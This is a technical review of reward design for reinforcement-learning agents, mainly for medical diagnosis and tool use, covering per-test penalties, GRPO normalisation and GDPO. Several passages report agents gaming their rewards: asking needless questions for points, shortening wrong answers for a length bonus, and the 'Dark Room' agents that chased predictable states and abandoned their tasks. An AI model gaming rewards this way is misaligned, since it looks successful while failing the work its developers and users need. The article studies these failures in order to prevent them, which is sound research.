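*EvoClinician* (2026) describes a benchmark that combines a basic charge for each turn, a further charge for each test and a limit on the number of turns.

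### Turns, tokens, money and discomfort

A length term also needs a unit, and the choice of unit changes what the agent learns. Hsu and colleagues estimated the cost of the tests that three models ordered on 100 rare-disease cases, using US government fee schedules:

| Model | Turns | Test cost per case | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 3.02 | $841 | 46% |
| o3-mini | 4.12 | $1,162 | 62% |
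| Qwen3.5-27B, trained | 4.14 | $1,011 | 70% |

The trained model and o3-mini took almost the same number of turns, but the trained model's tests cost 13% less. A penalty per turn would have penalized them almost equally. Counting turns also understates the number of tests when an agent orders several at once, so *Synthesize and Reward* counts calls against the budget instead, with three parallel calls counting as three.

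Penalizing tokens could lead agents to make more careless tool calls. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025), agents that wrote more reasoning before acting made fewer tool calls, and over 70% of those calls succeeded. Agents that reasoned briefly called tools more often and less successfully.

How much the model's computation matters depends on the task. In web search, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, point out that every reply stays in the transcript and is processed again on each later turn, so a wasted early call keeps adding computation. In medicine, the tests usually cost far more than the computation. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, estimate that running a model costs about $0.15 per case, while the tests cost thousands of dollars.

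Money doesn't capture discomfort either. A painless MRI scan costs more than a blood test, which requires a needle. Delay is separate from both, because a test that takes two days may be fine for a chronic rash but useless for a suspected burst appendix.

### A budget that changes from case to case

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DoctorAgent-RL*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to question a simulated patient, then give a diagnosis and recommend treatment. It cannot order tests. The reward is a plain sum of three scores:

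| Score | What happens | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Diagnosis matches the reference (word-level F1 × 5) | 0 to 5 |
| Accuracy | Recommendation matches the reference (word-level F1 × 5) | 0 to 5 |
| Information | The patient answers a question | +1 each |
| Information | The patient refuses to answer | −2 each |
| Compliance | A question breaks the format rules | −2 each |
| Compliance | No diagnosis within the allowed turns | −5 |

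Each training consultation had a random budget of 2 to 10 turns, and after every exchange the agent received a reminder of how many turns were left.

The −5 penalty makes even a wrong diagnosis better than another question at the last turn, because an answered question earns only 1 point and triggers the penalty. But nothing in the reward makes the agent stop before then. Every answered question earns a point whether or not it helps, so the reward effectively encourages extra turns. With ten turns, an agent that asks nine answerable questions and then gets everything wrong scores 9, while one that immediately gives a perfect diagnosis and recommendation scores 10. The information score discourages only questions that the patient won't answer, although Feng and colleagues call it a measure of efficiency.

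The number of turns is consistent with this. A judge model scored diagnoses and recommendations from 0 to 100:

| Training | Average score | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 6.3 |
| Supervised warm-up only | 47.4 | 9.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 48.4 | 5.8 |
| Both, with a fixed budget | 52.7 | 8.5 |
| Both, with varying budgets | 53.9 | 8.6 |

Varying the budget added 1.2 points and 0.1 turns, which is too little to justify the method by itself. Feng and colleagues justify it instead by reporting that the agent trained on a fixed budget kept to that budget even when they gave it a new one. The scores above can't confirm this, because both agents took about the same number of turns. It is plausible, though, because training with the same number every time doesn't reward an agent for using that number.

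Scores rose as the turn limit increased, quickly over the first few turns and then more slowly, without levelling off completely. However, extra turns did not make up for poor questioning. BioMistral, a medical model, took 9.1 turns, often repeated itself and scored 28.6, while GPT-4o scored 49.4 in 3.8 turns.

Stating a budget in the prompt may do little without training. Ye and colleagues tried it with an untrained 9-billion-parameter model on GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks that need web search and other tools. The model's calls rose slightly, from 8.26 to 8.50 per task, and its success rate fell from 40.2% to 35.4%.

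### Charging only for unnecessary tests

MedExAgent, which Gao and colleagues trained with a variant of GRPO, can question the patient and order tests. Its reward charges for the tests themselves:

$$R = R_{\text{dx}} + w_{\text{tool}}\,R_{\text{tool}} - w_{\text{cost}}\,R_{\text{cost}}.$$

$R_{\text{dx}}$ is the Jaccard overlap between the diagnosed and actual conditions, and $R_{\text{tool}}$ measures how well the agent's tests match those on record. For $R_{\text{cost}}$, every test gets a financial score and a discomfort score, each from 1 to 3. An X-ray has a discomfort score of 1, drawing blood 2 and a biopsy 3. Gao and colleagues add up both scores for all the unnecessary tests and divide by 6, the highest total one test can get.

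They set $w_{\text{tool}}$ to 0.5 and $w_{\text{cost}}$ to 0.1. The penalty for an unnecessary test therefore ranges from 0.033 to 0.1, so the largest penalty is only three times the smallest. Real test prices vary far more.

Gao and colleagues chose the weights by training for ten steps with each of four pairs and keeping the pair with the highest diagnosis reward. This method selects a penalty that helps diagnostic accuracy early in training, but that penalty may not reflect the burden of testing.

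The charge also overlaps with the relevance reward because it applies only to unnecessary tests, presumably those missing from the patient's record, which is the environment's only reference. An extra chest X-ray then both lowers the match with the record and incurs the charge. A biopsy that is on the record incurs no charge, even if the agent already knows the answer. The charge is therefore closer to a second relevance penalty, scaled by price and discomfort, than to a stopping rule.

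Gao and colleagues trained two more agents, each with one of the terms removed. PMC-Patients consists of published case reports, and AgentClinic is a benchmark that the agents had not trained on:

| Reward | PMC-Patients accuracy | Tests per case | AgentClinic accuracy | Tests per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 31.4% | 4.03 | 37.8% | 3.05 |
| No match with the record | 20.3% | 1.99 | 26.9% | 1.59 |
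| No cost | 9.4% | 9.51 | 26.4% | 7.68 |

Without the match, the agent ordered very few tests, which is the easiest way to avoid the charge. When the charge was removed instead, the agent ordered more than twice as many tests and became less accurate. On PMC-Patients, it scored below the 22.1% reached by a model with supervised training alone.

On PMC-Patients, the average similarity between this agent's diagnoses and the correct ones was 0.16, while every other model scored above 0.46, including some that were right only 12% of the time. Wrong disease names usually resemble the right one a little, so a score this low suggests that many of the agent's consultations ended with no diagnosis. If so, the penalty mainly taught the agent to finish its consultations with a diagnosis. Gao and colleagues suggest instead that this agent was trying to raise its diagnosis reward by collecting as much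 information as possible, but extra information should not make diagnoses so much worse.

### Accuracy against money

Nori and colleagues measure cost in dollars. Their benchmark, SDBench, turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive consultations. A language model holds the case file and reveals only what the doctor or agent asks for. Test prices come from a large US health system's price list, and each visit costs $300.

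Consecutive questions count as one $300 visit, which ends when the agent orders a test. Ten questions in a row therefore cost $300, but one more question after a blood test costs another $300. This gives the agent a reason to finish its questions before ordering a test, which a charge per turn would not.

Nori and colleagues also built MAI-DxO, in which one model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one looks for cheaper alternatives and one checks for errors. A version with a budget also sees estimated prices and can cancel tests. The results below use OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model:

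| Who diagnosed | Accuracy | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The comparison disadvantages the physicians, who were generalists given cases that would normally go to specialists, could not look anything up, and saw only 56 of the cases.

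The comparison between o3 and MAI-DxO is more useful here, because o3 spent 70% less within MAI-DxO without losing accuracy. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser first and got it right for $795. Much of o3's spending was evidently waste. Across ordinary models, however, higher spending usually went with higher accuracy. Nori and colleagues call the weaker models' savings a "false economy", because those models never considered the diseases that the missing tests would have confirmed.

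MAI-DxO relies on prompting, so none of this spending affected a training reward, but the same figures can help a designer set one. Removing the budget costs $2,339 more per case and raises accuracy by 2 percentage points, or about $117,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. This estimate is rough because 2 points is only about six cases. A designer who values a correct diagnosis at $50,000 would keep the budget and, if a correct answer scores 1, would subtract 0.02 from the reward for a $1,000 scan.

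The same calculation can favour spending more. *CDPR* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter agent to consider the price of tests. On its hardest dataset, the agent diagnosed 30.1% of cases correctly at $17 per case, while the 14-billion-parameter DiagAgent diagnosed 34.2% at $263. *CDPR* presents this as a good trade for real clinics, since accuracy is 4 points lower at about a sixteenth of the cost. But each additional correct diagnosis from DiagAgent cost about $5,900, well below its value if a correct diagnosis is worth $50,000. The two agents also differ in size and training, so the accuracy gap is not due to spending alone.

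Training can also cut testing costs without reducing accuracy. In *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an untrained agent spent almost $200 more on tests per diagnosis than the trained one. Ordering every available test gave very good accuracy but more than tripled the cost.

SDBench has no healthy patients, so it can't measure how often an agent diagnoses a disease that isn't there. Nori and colleagues also acknowledge that their costs do not include discomfort, risk or delay.

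### Rewards for fewer tool calls

Researchers have studied efficient tool use most closely in fields other than medicine, where the tools are usually web search and Python. *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently* (Wang, 2025) introduced OTC-PO, a reward that favours correct answers reached with fewer tool calls. It cut calls by up to 68.3% at comparable accuracy.

Later work tries to direct the pressure at easy tasks. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, argue that a uniform penalty also discourages calls that hard questions need. They sample 16 rollouts per question and forbid tools in at least two, to find out whether the model can manage without them. If $d$ is the share of rollouts that fail, $k$ the number of calls and $k_{\min}$ the fewest calls in any correct rollout, they multiply the reward by

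$$d + (1-d)\,e^{-\beta(k - k_{\min})}.$$

Suppose the extra calls reduce the exponential to 0.5. A correct answer with those calls keeps 53% of its reward if 15 of the 16 rollouts are correct, and 97% if only one is. Compared with GRPO, the method reduced calls by 18% to 25% across three models and improved average performance by 7% to 10%. The method also changes how strongly individual tokens affect the update, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

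*AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) penalizes tool calls only in correct rollouts, and only on tasks where more than a fifth of the rollouts succeed. With at most four calls allowed, a rollout with $k$ calls loses $\lambda\sin(\pi k/8)$. The first call lowers the reward by $0.38\lambda$ and the fourth by only a further $0.08\lambda$, so the incentive is strongest for avoiding tools entirely. This suits GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where a 7-billion-parameter model's calls fell from 0.83 to 0.02 per problem and its accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. On the much harder AIME 2024 competition problems, calls fell only from 2.02 to 1.45, and accuracy rose from 33.8% to 37.1%. Accuracy on AMC 2023, another competition, fell from 74.7% to 72.3%.

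When every rollout in a group is correct, GRPO's normalisation magnifies even a small penalty for calls, so a correct answer with extra calls can get a negative advantage. Fang and Sun therefore normalise correctness and calls separately and limit the effect of calls. *Act Wisely* (Yan, 2026) also separates the two goals, so that the agent learns first to solve tasks and then to make fewer calls. The resulting model made far fewer calls and was more accurate.

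Another weakness of OTC-PO is that it measures calls against the shortest correct rollout in the group, so the standard tightens as the agent improves. When Ye and colleagues reproduced it with a 27-billion-parameter model, calls fell to 0.01 per rollout after step 300. Two smaller models did not collapse in this way.

Their alternative fixes a budget for each task before training. A judge model reduces a successful solution to its essential steps, which set the budget $B$, and lists the evidence those steps require. The cost of a rollout is

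$$u = \frac{\text{calls} + \text{repeated calls}}{B} + \text{share of the evidence not found},$$

and a correct answer earns $1 + 0.5\tanh(1-u)$ at the default setting. For a task with a budget of four calls:

| Correct answer after | Cost $u$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 calls, all the evidence found | 0.5 | 1.23 |
| 4 calls, all the evidence found | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 8 calls, all the evidence found | 2.0 | 0.62 |
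| No calls, no evidence | 1.0 | 1.00 |

A lucky guess saves calls but earns nothing extra for it, because the missing evidence costs as much as the whole budget. Wrong answers get partial credit for the evidence they found, but always less than any correct answer. A tag in the prompt tells the agent whether calls are expensive or cheap, so the user can choose how much effort it makes. The results on GAIA were:

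| Model | Untrained | OTC-PO | Expensive calls | Cheap calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 40.2%, 8.26 calls | 40.6%, 5.01 calls | 39.8%, 3.42 calls | 43.8%, 4.44 calls |
| 27 billion parameters | 51.3%, 10.66 calls | 52.1%, 5.57 calls | 57.4%, 5.20 calls | 54.7%, 6.12 calls |

The larger OTC-PO model is a checkpoint from before the collapse.

### Useful savings and harmful ones

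Ye and colleagues found that before training, 15.6% of the 9-billion-parameter model's runs reached the limit of 20 calls, and almost all of those runs gave wrong answers. Training with a high penalty per call cut this share to 1.4%, which accounted for more than half of the total reduction in calls. Many of the removed calls came from repetitive loops. Removing such calls does not reduce accuracy and can improve it, because an agent stuck in a loop never answers.

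But a judge model classified 21% of the removed calls as necessary. The trained model's success rate also fell under both tags on all four sets of shorter questions it had not trained on. On one set, it fell from 75.8% to 63.2% when calls were tagged expensive and to 70.4% when they were tagged cheap. These questions had fewer wasted calls to remove, so cutting calls in the same way left the model with less evidence. The 27-billion-parameter model did not lose accuracy significantly on these questions, so this loss isn't inevitable.

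Penalties for testing are especially likely to discourage tests for rare diseases. Suppose each test carries a penalty of 0.03, and a test changes a wrong answer to a right one for one patient in 50. If answers are marked only right or wrong, the test adds 0.02 to the expected score, so under the stopping rule the agent should skip it. If the disease is an emergency that scores −10 when missed and 1 when caught, the test adds 0.22, far more than the penalty. A penalty that looks reasonable on its own can therefore be much too high if the outcome reward treats all mistakes alike. Even with graded utilities, Murphy and Saenz's outcome-only agent asked too few questions in the diagnostic task at a penalty of 0.03 each, so a sensible penalty does not guarantee that training will find the best policy.

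Scaling the charge by difficulty, as Chen and colleagues do, helps less than it might seem, because the training program measures difficulty by counting failed rollouts and the agent can't see that count. Suppose 49 patients with the same opening complaint have appendicitis and one has something rarer. If the agent usually guesses appendicitis, the 49 count as easy and carry the full charge for a scan, while the rare case counts as hard and carries almost none. Until it orders the scan, the agent can't tell which kind of patient it has, or which charge applies.

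## What the weights do, and when they fail

In a composite reward, a part with a weight of 0.5 often doesn't count half as much as one with a weight of 1, because GRPO rescales the total rewards separately for each group of rollouts. For some patients, the weight has no effect.

### Weight, range and spread

People use "weight" loosely for three quantities. The weight proper is the number that multiplies a part of the reward. The range is the difference between the highest and lowest scores that part can take. The spread is the standard deviation of the part's scores among the rollouts in one group.

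In ToolRL's reward, the match score for tool calls and the formatting score both have a weight of 1, but the match score runs from −3 to 3 and the formatting score from 0 to 1. The match score can therefore change the total by up to six times as much as the formatting score can.

The spread of each score matters even more, because GRPO learns only from differences within a group. Suppose the agent produces five rollouts for the patient with abdominal pain. A correct diagnosis has a weight of 1, and the F1 score for the choice of tests has a weight of 0.5. If three of the five diagnoses are right, the diagnosis scores have a standard deviation of 0.55. If the F1 scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, their weighted spread is 0.05, so the diagnosis has about eleven times as much influence on the update. If all five diagnoses are right for another patient, only the choice of tests influences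 the update, although the weights are the same.

In symbols, let $r_{k,i}$ be rollout $i$'s score on part $k$, $\bar r_k$ the group's average on that part, and $\sigma_R$ the standard deviation of the totals. Then

$$A_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_R}\sum_k w_k\,(r_{k,i} - \bar r_k), \qquad \sigma_R^2 = \sum_k \sum_l w_k w_l\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_k, r_l).$$

The covariance is positive when two parts tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to show how one part can dominate the total. In its example of four rollouts and three rewards, the variance of one reward makes up 91% of the variance of the total. The other two rewards are almost perfectly correlated, but they hardly affect the scaling of the update.

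### When the weight cancels out

Suppose a reward adds up 1 point for a correct diagnosis, the F1 score for the choice of tests with a weight of 0.5, and a length bonus of 0.2 for finishing within six turns. Five rollouts for one patient get the totals below. Their mean is 0.977. Their sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$, is 0.570. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the advantages:

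| Total | 1.475 | 1.30 | 0.475 | 1.386 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | 0.87 | 0.57 | −0.88 | 0.72 | −1.28 |

Now suppose that every diagnosis is right, every rollout earns the same length bonus, and only the test score $f_i$ differs. If $w$ is the weight on that score and $C$ is everything the rollouts have in common, the total is $R_i = C + w f_i$. The mean is $C + w\bar f$ and the standard deviation is $w\sigma_f$, so

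$$A_i = \frac{(C + w f_i) - (C + w\bar f)}{w\,\sigma_f} = \frac{f_i - \bar f}{\sigma_f}.$$

Any positive weight cancels, so cutting it from 0.5 to 0.005 would not change the advantages. If the F1 scores are 0.50, 0.52, 0.54, 0.56 and 0.58, the advantages are −1.26, −0.63, 0, 0.63 and 1.26. The rollout with the lowest F1 score, 0.04 below average, affects the model about as strongly as the worst rollout in the table, whose total was 0.73 below average. Training programs usually add a tiny constant to the denominator, but this makes the weight matter only when the weighted spread is about as small as the constant.

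The same algebra applies when every diagnosis is wrong. All-correct groups become more common as the agent improves. If each rollout independently has a 60% chance of the right diagnosis, all five are right in 8% of groups. At 90%, all five are right in 59% of groups. A secondary term that seemed harmless early in training can therefore determine most of the updates later.

Only the common scale cancels, so if two secondary terms vary, the ratio between their weights still matters. This is one reason $\lambda$ affected the number of questions in Murphy and Saenz's experiments, where it traded off against a fixed penalty per question.

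A full-sized update from a secondary term can be useful. If all the diagnoses are right, the agent should next learn to choose better tests. The update causes problems when the differences are noise, or when the agent can raise the score without getting better at the task.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation sets a minimum level of noise in each update, and that this minimum is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward. If the standard deviation falls to a tenth, the minimum rises a hundredfold. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) concludes that the division helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. In its experiments with a learned reward model, dropping the division improved the quality and variety of the outputs. This is a concern for any relevance score that relies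 on a judge model to match test names, since two equally good lists may differ by 0.02 because of a judging error.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, studied a score that agents could raise without doing the task. The agents carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation, and received 10 points for success and nothing for failure. They also earned a small reward whenever they predicted their next observation more accurately than they had predicted the previous one. Many groups contained only failures, where the prediction reward could supply most of the differences in reward. The agents settled into situations they could predict almost perfectly and stopped completing tasks. Weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on the prediction reward produced amplified advantages of about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and the agents ended with success rates of 1%, 0% and 1%. When Wang removed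 only the division by the standard deviation, the agent did as well as one trained without the prediction reward.

The updates were unusually large because this setup normalised the rewards of individual steps in pools of up to 200, where a single advantage can reach about 14. With five rollouts and one score per rollout, an advantage cannot exceed 1.8, so the updates would be smaller, but the weight would still cancel.

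### Reward collapse and separate normalisation

Normalising the total also hides how many goals a rollout achieved. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, call this reward collapse. Their example has two rollouts and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. In a diagnostic task, one reward could be for the right diagnosis and the other for the right tests:

| Totals of the two rollouts | GRPO advantages | With separate normalisation |
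|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| Equal | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

GRPO gives a rollout that achieves both goals the same advantage as one that achieves a single goal, if the other rollout achieves neither. The remedy from Liu and colleagues, who work mainly at NVIDIA, is group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO). It normalises each reward separately within the group, then applies the weights, and finally normalises the result over the whole training batch:

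$$A_{k,i} = \frac{r_{k,i} - \bar r_k}{\sigma_k}, \qquad A_i = \sum_k w_k A_{k,i}, \qquad \hat A_i = \frac{A_i - \mu_{\text{batch}}}{\sigma_{\text{batch}} + \epsilon}.$$

The last step stops the advantages from growing as designers add more rewards. Without it, some training runs failed to converge.

With GDPO, the weight no longer cancels within a group. In the group where only F1 differed, a weight of 0.5 gives advantages of up to 0.63 before the batch step, and a weight of 0.05 gives advantages a tenth as large. The batch step divides the advantages in every group by the same number, so the weight keeps its effect as long as other groups in the batch differ on the diagnosis.

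GDPO doesn't always separate rollouts that have the same total reward. For example, three rollouts that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other each have a total of 1. With equal weights, their normalised scores on the two rewards are exact opposites and add up to zero for every rollout, although Liu and colleagues suggest that GDPO would separate them.

It's also debatable whether an algorithm should distinguish between rollouts with equal total rewards. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to caption images, proves that GRPO can't distinguish between combinations of rewards with the same sum, and treats this as a defect. But if the weights reflect the trade-offs the designer wants, rollouts with equal totals are equally good, and GRPO should treat them alike. GDPO makes those trade-offs vary from group to group, because a point on any reward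 counts for more when the group's rollouts differ less on it.

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which separate normalisation reverses the ranking. The agent has nearly mastered one of two rewards, and its scores on that reward differ by only 0.05 either way. Separate normalisation turns these differences into advantages of ±1.41, almost as large as the 1.73 for the one rollout in four that did well on the other reward. If that rollout also gets the −1.41, its total is 0.32. A rollout that gets −0.58 for doing badly on the other reward, but also gets the +1.41, has a total of 0.84. If the nearly mastered reward was for choosing tests and the other was for the diagnosis, training would favour a wrong diagnosis over the only right one. A weight below about 0.8 on the test score would rank the right diagnosis first again, so GDPO still needs well-chosen weights.

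### How well separate normalisation works

Liu and colleagues compared the algorithms by training Qwen models on ToolRL's tool-calling task, five times with each method. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO raised average accuracy on the Berkeley benchmark from 30.2% to 32.8% and the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.3% to 80.7%. Accuracy on the benchmark's multi-turn tasks stayed below 5% for both model sizes, so the gain comes almost entirely from single-turn tasks.

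They also tried a simpler remedy, adding up the rewards as usual but not dividing by the standard deviation. This distinguishes a total of 2 from a total of 1 in the two-rollout example, but accuracy was 29.3%, slightly below ordinary GRPO's, and none of the outputs had the correct format.

The same change had rescued Wang's agents. One possible explanation fits both results. The match score has six times the range of the formatting score, so formatting may have driven the updates mainly in groups with tied match scores. Dividing by the standard deviation magnified the effect of formatting in those groups, and removing the division removed that magnification. Magnifying a secondary term would then help when the term is easy to measure and worth learning, as correct formatting is, and hurt when the agent can exploit it.

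Later comparisons by other researchers are less favourable to GDPO. He and colleagues repeated the tool-calling experiment with a newer version of the benchmark, and Hu and colleagues trained coding models on a sum of seven rewards:

| Test | Model size (parameters) | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, original comparison | 1.5 billion | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | 3 billion | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| Tool calls, newer benchmark | 1.5 billion | 32.6% | 33.8% |
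| | 3 billion | 36.3% | 35.6% |
| Code | 0.5 billion | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| | 1.5 billion | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| | 3 billion | 43.3% | 43.4% |
| | 7 billion | 47.3% | 48.9% |

Designers already use GDPO for search agents, for example in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026). But Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training runs, reports that normalising five rewards separately failed on a multi-turn search agent. None of the four versions tried beat the same agent trained on a single total reward. Verma attributes this to correlation between the rewards. A rollout that searches well also tends to support its answer well and make more calls, so the separate advantages partly cancel. However, one version was unstable and another ran out of memory, so those two may have failed for other reasons.

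Hu and colleagues propose CorrGRPO, which preserves the trade-offs the designer set between rewards. GRPO divides the weighted sum by the standard deviation of the total reward. CorrGRPO keeps the same weighted sum but divides it by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between rewards, including each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. If only one reward varies, the sum of correlations is 1, so an F1 score 0.04 above average, with a weight of 0.5, gets an advantage of 0.02 instead of 1.26. In the coding tests, average accuracy was between 0.8 and 4.2 points higher with CorrGRPO than with GRPO.

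The formula can fail when the reward includes a length term. If only the long rollouts in a group reach the right diagnosis, and nothing else varies, correctness and brevity are exactly opposed. The correlations then add up to zero and the algorithm divides by a tiny constant, so the advantages could be enormous unless the program limits them.

### Lowering the weight, or gating the reward

Liu and colleagues tested whether lowering the weight on length keeps an agent from favoring brevity too much. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics. A correct answer earned 1 point, and any answer of at most 4,000 tokens, correct or not, had the length weight added to its reward. Before training, the model solved 55.4% of AIME problems, and 85.6% of its answers were over the limit.

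They then gated the length reward so that only correct answers could earn it:

$$\tilde r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{length}} & \text{if the answer is correct,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The table gives accuracy on AIME, followed by the share of answers over the limit:

| Length weight | GRPO, not gated | GDPO, not gated | GRPO, gated | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
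| 1.00 | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% | 53.3%, 29.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2%, 2.5% | 54.4%, 1.5% | 55.5%, 38.3% | 56.0%, 31.9% |
| 0.50 | 52.1%, 2.3% | 53.8%, 0.8% | 56.5%, 43.8% | 57.7%, 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3%, 4.9% | 54.7%, 3.9% | 56.8%, 51.2% | 57.7%, 32.8% |

Without the gate, halving the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.5 barely changed the share of long answers. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect, and even then very few answers were over the limit. Liu and colleagues explain that writing less is easier than solving harder problems. With either algorithm, the model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell.

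The scores also explain why the agent shortens answers when it shouldn't. At a length weight of 1, a short wrong answer scores as much as a long correct one. At lower weights the correct answer does better, but on a problem the model can't solve, a short answer still scores higher than a long one. If every attempt in a group is wrong, GRPO cancels the length weight, so lowering it doesn't weaken the push towards shorter answers. The gate removes this push by giving wrong answers zero reward, whatever their length.

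With the gate, each reduction in the weight led to more over-length answers. The increase was gradual with GRPO, but with GDPO nearly all of it came between weights of 1 and 0.75. Gating GDPO's length reward at a weight of 1 raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of over-length answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the accuracy gain is between one and two problems. Average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks rose by less, from 68.8% to 70.4%.

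GDPO stops the weight from cancelling in groups where every answer is correct, which the gate doesn't do. This may be why the two worked best together.

These experiments used single-answer mathematics problems, so applying their results to agents that act over many turns is an inference. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, whereas an agent can get a new test result by taking another turn. The reason for the gate also applies to agents, since a quick wrong diagnosis deserves no bonus for speed, but the best weight is probably different.

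The closest multi-turn evidence comes from Verma's search agent. Its original reward added a score for the answer to a bonus for using the retrieved text, and subtracted penalties for tool calls, repeated searches and malformed requests. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the reward kept rising while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma then multiplied everything except the answer score by a gate. If $f$ is the answer's word-level F1 score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, the new reward is

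$$R = f + f\,\sigma(f)\,(\text{bonus} - \text{penalties}).$$

The gate is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a perfect one. Because it is smooth, it gives partial credit for partly correct answers. Verma reports that the agent no longer gained reward by getting worse, and argues that the gate must be smooth to keep the reward differentiable, but GRPO never differentiates the reward.

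Gating the penalties on correctness means nothing discourages waste on questions the agent gets wrong. In CARE-PO's experiments, a gated penalty would have missed almost all the runs that hit the call limit. Penalties for actions that are never useful, such as repeating an identical search, should therefore apply to every rollout.

Capping a relevance reward, as Hsu and colleagues do, is usually better than gating it, because a capped reward can still guide the agent when every diagnosis in a group is wrong.

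A gate can depend on something other than a correct answer. In *Decomposer*, Kim, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) train a model to turn music files into programs, and reward accuracy and readability only if the program runs. Ye, Saveris and colleagues reward a well-written caption only if its length falls between a lower and an upper limit. A similar lower limit on the evidence a diagnostic agent gathers could prevent a lucky guess from earning the speed bonus.

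### Weights that change during training

Agents learn some parts of a reward sooner than others. In He and colleagues' tool-calling runs, the match score levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while formatting took much longer. Their method, SAW, recalculates the weights for every batch. Each weight is proportional to the reward's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean), so rewards that vary more relative to their mean get more weight.

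SAW raised tool-calling accuracy by between 0.1 and 1.0 percentage points, depending on the model and algorithm. It raised the average summary score, out of 20, from 18.2 to 18.8 with GRPO and from 18.8 to 19.1 with GDPO. It added less than 3% to training time. The gains are small, and He and colleagues tested only two rewards at a time.

The method would also reduce the weight on diagnosis as the agent improved. If a share $p$ of diagnoses is right, the coefficient of variation is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 3 at 10% accuracy, 1 at 50% and 0.33 at 90%. A lower weight makes sense if the remaining errors are mostly noise, but not if they are missed emergencies. Designers can multiply SAW's weights by fixed priorities, but this only slows the shift. The coefficient also depends on where a scale's zero is set. Adding 1 to every test score leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged but lowers that score's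 weight under SAW.

An earlier method, *MO-GRPO* (2025), rescales each reward by its variance so that all of them contribute equally without manual tuning. This suits translation and instruction-following, which it was tested on, better than clinical diagnosis, where a correct answer should count for more than a well-organized list of tests.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, adjust weights according to progress instead. They give each reward a target, and its weight rises while the average score is below the target and falls once the score is above it. Rises are faster than falls, changes are gradual, and every weight has an upper and a lower limit. They trained a 14-billion-parameter judge model on rewards for its verdict, the quality of its simulated discussion, efficiency and format, and measured its accuracy on two benchmarks:

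| Training method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, fixed weights | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| GRPO, changing weights | 90.0% | 85.6% |
| GDPO, fixed weights | 89.7% | 85.0% |
| GDPO, changing weights | 91.3% | 87.5% |

Changing the weights helped with both algorithms. But this model writes a single long judgement and gathers no information, so the result may not apply to agents. The targets also need to be achievable. If a good diagnostician would match only half of a patient's reference list, the weight on matching would keep rising under a 90% target until it reached its limit.

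### Choosing the weights

For a diagnostic agent, these results suggest the following procedure.

1. State the acceptable exchange rates before training, for example in dollars per correct diagnosis. Then score a few imaginary rollouts by hand and check that a clinician would rank them in the same order as their totals.

2. In a trial run, log each part's weighted spread within groups, and the share of groups in which every diagnosis is right or every one is wrong. If a secondary term drives many updates through tiny differences, limit how much the algorithm can magnify them. For example, Zhan and colleagues' floor of 0.125 on the standard deviation would reduce the largest advantage in the F1 example from 1.26 to 0.16 at a weight of 0.5, and the weight would no longer cancel.

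3. Gate any bonus for brevity on a correct diagnosis. Cap the relevance reward so that a perfect list of tests can't make up for a wrong diagnosis.

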